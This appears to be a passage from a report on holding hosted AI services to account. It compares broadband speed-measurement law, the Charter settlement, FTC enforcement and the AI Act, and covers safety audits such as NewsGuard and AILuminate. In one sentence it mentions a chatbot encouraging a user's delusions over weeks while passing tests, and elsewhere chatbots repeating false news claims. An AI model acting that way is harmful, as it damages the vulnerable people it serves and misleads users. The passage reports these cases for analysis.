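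A provider can also change the service levels it promises. The 19 May 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* set the uptime target at 99.5% without exceptions. Six weeks later, a new version lowered the target to 95% for models that Google designates for "shorter availability" and removed their speed target. Permitted downtime for those models rose from 3.6 to 36 hours a month, so a customer could lose a full day of service without receiving a credit.

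### Certified measurements in broadband law

In the European Union, measurements from a certified tool can establish that a broadband provider broke its contract. Article 4(4) of Regulation (EU) 2015/2120 covers service that falls significantly short of the performance stated in the contract, either continuously or at regular intervals. If a monitoring mechanism certified by the national regulator establishes the shortfall, the law treats it as "non-conformity of performance", and the customer is entitled to the remedies available under national law. The regulation also requires fixed-line providers to state minimum, normal, maximum and advertised speeds in the contract, so the measurements can be compared with them.

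Since December 2021, Germans with a slow fixed line have been able to use a desktop app from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, to support a claim to a lower bill or immediate termination of the contract. The regulator's *Net Neutrality in Germany 2025/2026* explains that, under European guidelines, a tool that a regulator itself provides for this purpose counts as certified.

The customer has to take 30 measurements within 14 days, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Die Desktop-App der Breitbandmessung aus Sicht des Nutzers*, the app's user guide. They take ten on each of three days, with at least one day off between them. Each day also needs a break of at least three hours between the fifth and sixth measurements. The line falls short if any one of these is true:

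1. It reached 90% of the maximum speed on fewer than two of the three days.
2. It reached the normal speed in fewer than 90% of the measurements.
3. It dropped below the minimum speed on at least two of the three days.

Take a contract with a maximum of 100 megabits per second, a normal speed of 80 and a minimum of 60:

| Day | Fastest result | Slowest result | Results of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
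| 1 | 93 | 64 | 8 of 10 |
| 2 | 88 | 58 | 7 of 10 |
| 3 | 91 | 66 | 8 of 10 |

The line reached 90 on two days and fell below 60 on only one, so it passes on the maximum and minimum speeds. But only 23 of the 30 results reached the normal speed, and the rule requires 27, so the customer has proof of a shortfall. The law then reduces the payment in proportion to the shortfall, so if the service was 15% worse than agreed, a €40 bill falls by €6. The statute doesn't specify the calculation further, so the parties could still dispute which of the three speeds to use.

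Thirty measurements are few enough for luck to matter. If a line reaches its normal speed exactly 90% of the time and the results are independent, it will fail the second test about 35% of the time. At 95%, it will fail about 6% of the time. A cautious provider therefore has to reach the promised speed more than 90% of the time or promise a lower speed.

In 2025, 32,339 people began such a set of measurements, and only 7,598 finished one. Nearly all the completed sets showed a shortfall, but this doesn't mean that nearly all German lines are too slow, because Bundesnetzagentur found that people tended to stop when their results were good. The median download speed was 78.8% of the agreed maximum in the unfinished sets and 58.3% in the finished ones. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) warns that the regulator's much larger collection of ordinary speed tests isn't representative either. In that collection,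 45.9% of users on fixed lines got their full contractual maximum.

A customer with proof still has to confront the provider, and perhaps sue, because the regulator leaves individual claims to the civil courts. Since the start of 2026, the regulator has also lacked the capacity to pursue every complaint, so it contacts providers only about particularly bad cases.

Germany extended the procedure to mobile internet in April 2026. Bundesnetzagentur's *Handreichung bezüglich eines Überwachungsmechanismus* (2026) requires people to test outdoors, standing more or less still, with the case off the phone. They must start each measurement by hand, up to six a day for up to five days. The regulator decided against automatic tests because it thought manual ones gave users more control over the conditions and would hold up better legally. If the results prove a shortfall, the app produces a digitally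 signed report that the customer can send to the provider.

A certified tool for hosted AI services would be easier to build because it could run on a server and send requests automatically, with no Wi-Fi or phone case to distort the results. But most AI providers don't promise a speed or accuracy in their contracts, so there would usually be no promised figure to compare the results with. Adding those promises to contracts would probably help buyers more than certifying another speed test.

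### The British right to leave

Britain relies on a voluntary code that lets customers leave their provider. Ofcom's *Better Broadband Speed Information* (2018) requires signatories to tell each customer a minimum guaranteed download speed before the sale. On cable and full-fibre lines, this is at least half the advertised speed. On lines that slow down with distance, it is set so that about a tenth of similar customers get a slower speed, with an adjustment for evening congestion.

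If the speed falls below the guarantee, the provider has 30 days to fix it. After that, the customer can leave without a penalty and cancel a phone or television package bought with the broadband. The provider calculates the guaranteed speed from its own tests, whereas a German customer relies on the regulator's app.

Ofcom's *Voluntary Codes of Practice on Better Broadband Speeds* (2022) reports that providers fixed 95% of the problems with customers' lines within 30 days. About a fifth of the rest, or roughly 1% of all problems, ended with the customer leaving or choosing an alternative. The figures come from the providers, and Ofcom asked some of them to keep better records. Still, the figures suggest that the right to leave works mainly by making providers repair lines.

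A right to end the contract early would do little for most buyers of AI services, who pay per request and can stop at any time. It would matter to a company that had reserved capacity for a year. That company could ask for a clause that lets it leave if the endpoint's accuracy stays below an agreed percentage of a reference deployment's accuracy for 30 days.

### New York's case against Charter

In December 2015 New York's attorney general asked residents to test their internet speed and send in the results. The office was investigating whether Time Warner Cable and other providers delivered what they advertised. In February 2017 it sued Charter, which had bought Time Warner Cable the year before. By then it had examined hundreds of thousands of subscriber speed tests and the company's internal messages.

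The complaint alleged that Time Warner Cable had promised speeds it knew it couldn't deliver. Allegedly, wired connections on its faster plans were up to 70% slower than promised, and Wi-Fi was slower still. The attorney general also alleged that the company had rented out old modems that couldn't reach the speeds its customers were paying for.

Some of the allegations concerned the FCC's broadband programme, whose code of conduct Time Warner Cable had signed. According to the complaint, the company persuaded the FCC to exclude results from volunteers with outdated modems by promising to replace such modems for its customers, then failed to replace many of them. If this is true, the company improved its score by changing which homes counted, without having to tamper with any measuring device.

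Charter pointed to its good results in the FCC's reports. It also argued that federal rules let a participating company use those results to describe its speeds, and that a state couldn't punish it for doing so. A trial judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2018, and an appeals court upheld that decision in June. Neither court decided whether the allegations were true, because at that stage judges ask only whether the claims could succeed if they were.

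A good federal score and widespread slow service could both have been real. The FCC's programme tested popular plans over a wired connection on idle lines, whereas the attorney general's case was largely about fast plans, old modems and Wi-Fi. The subscribers' tests probably overstated the problem, because the subscribers were self-selected. Speed tests also couldn't show that the company knew its service was slow, so the internal messages mattered a great deal.

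Charter settled in December 2018 for $174.2 million, of which $62.5 million was refunds to more than 700,000 customers. The rest was the retail value of free streaming and television channels, which presumably cost Charter much less to provide. Charter also had to describe its advertised speeds as "wired" and back them up with regular testing. The settlement ended the case before a trial, so no court decided whether Time Warner Cable had inflated its results in the federal tests.

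The case is a warning to AI monitors that providers can use a good rating as a defence. A provider accused of serving poor answers could point to an accuracy index of 98, even if the feature that failed was never tested for the index. A monitor can make this defence harder to use by publishing exactly which workloads, settings and account types each score covers.

### The legal position of AI services in 2026

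No law gives buyers of hosted AI services the equivalent of Article 4(4), so they mostly have to rely on general rules against false claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate on general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

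A provider that advertises 99.9% uptime or a model at full precision is making a similarly specific claim. Cases based only on a model's name would be harder. If a provider sells "GLM-5.3" and serves it at 4-bit precision without saying so, a regulator would have to show that buyers were misled about something that mattered to them. Several 4-bit endpoints did as well as the reference in the accuracy index, which would help the provider's defense. If someone could prove that a provider had secretly substituted a smaller model, that case would be much easier to prosecute.

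A statistical test from outside probably wouldn't be enough proof on its own, but it could give an attorney general a reason to demand the provider's deployment records, which would show what the machines had loaded. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator seems to have decided a public case on the basis of a monitor's measurements of an AI endpoint.

Many buyers of these services are businesses, which limits the use of consumer law. The EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices protects only consumers, although a separate one covers misleading advertising to businesses. Rival providers may have a better chance, since US law lets a company sue a competitor whose false advertising takes away its customers. A provider that pays to serve a model faithfully also has a clear interest in exposing a competitor that only pretends to.

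The European Commission has much stronger powers under the EU's AI Act, but they address different problems. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task). It can demand documents, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can request the source code as well as the API access that any monitor would have. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

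The rules cover topics that include technical documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, serious risks to the public. They set no minimum uptime or speed. They apply mainly to the company that puts a model on the market, which usually excludes a company that only hosts someone else's open-weight model. Under the Commission's guidelines, modifying a model generally makes a company responsible for it only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Quantization uses almost none, so a host could degrade a model considerably this way without becoming responsible for it under these rules.

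Monitoring could still support enforcement. The Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the Commission if they think its maker has broken the rules. A dated record of a change in the model's behaviour would make such a complaint more credible, especially if the maker had not announced the change.

### Conduct that service monitors do not cover

A monitor sees only the replies to its own requests, so it can't tell whether a provider stores those requests, who reads them or whether they end up in training data. OpenRouter lets customers exclude providers that may store data, or accept only endpoints with "zero data retention", but no probe can confirm that a company deleted something. A monitor could plant a unique made-up fact in its prompts and later ask new models about it. A correct answer would suggest that the prompts had been used for training, but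 the provider might still be storing them even if no model knew the fact.

Harm to other users is equally hard to see. A chatbot may encourage one person's delusions over weeks of private conversation while answering every test question correctly. Evidence of such harm comes from users, their families, court cases and the company's own records. A public collection of complaints, such as the AI Incident Database, works more like Downdetector than Artificial Analysis because it depends on people noticing and reporting problems.

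Models that a company uses only internally have no public endpoint, so an outside monitor can't test them. The AI Act largely excludes these models unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 goes a little further by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, though the state still depends on the developers' own accounts.

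Some groups test the safety of public models repeatedly. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, began monthly audits of ten leading chatbots in July 2024. It asked each chatbot about ten false claims from the news, phrasing each claim in three ways. On average, the chatbots repeated the false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, which probably explains much of the rise. The false claims also changed from month to month, and each chatbot's score is based on only 30 answers, so a score of 35% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

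MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the AILuminate benchmark, which grades how well AI systems avoid dangerous replies to thousands of prompts about twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm. It keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. But MLCommons releases the benchmark in periodic editions, and a grade doesn't show whether the same model behaves differently at another provider or after an update.

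No group seems to publish safety results for each endpoint as regularly as Artificial Analysis publishes speeds. For open-weight models, a monitor could simply send the same dangerous requests to every endpoint and to a reference deployment, then compare how often each one complied. Telling a 4% failure rate from a 2% one would take roughly 1,100 prompts per endpoint, but most could be short, so the cost would be modest. A bigger obstacle is that many providers forbid such requests and may close the account of anyone who sends them. Researchers have asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to suspend or sue people who test safety in good faith. Continuous safety monitoring would need such a promise from every provider it covered, or from the routers it used to reach them.
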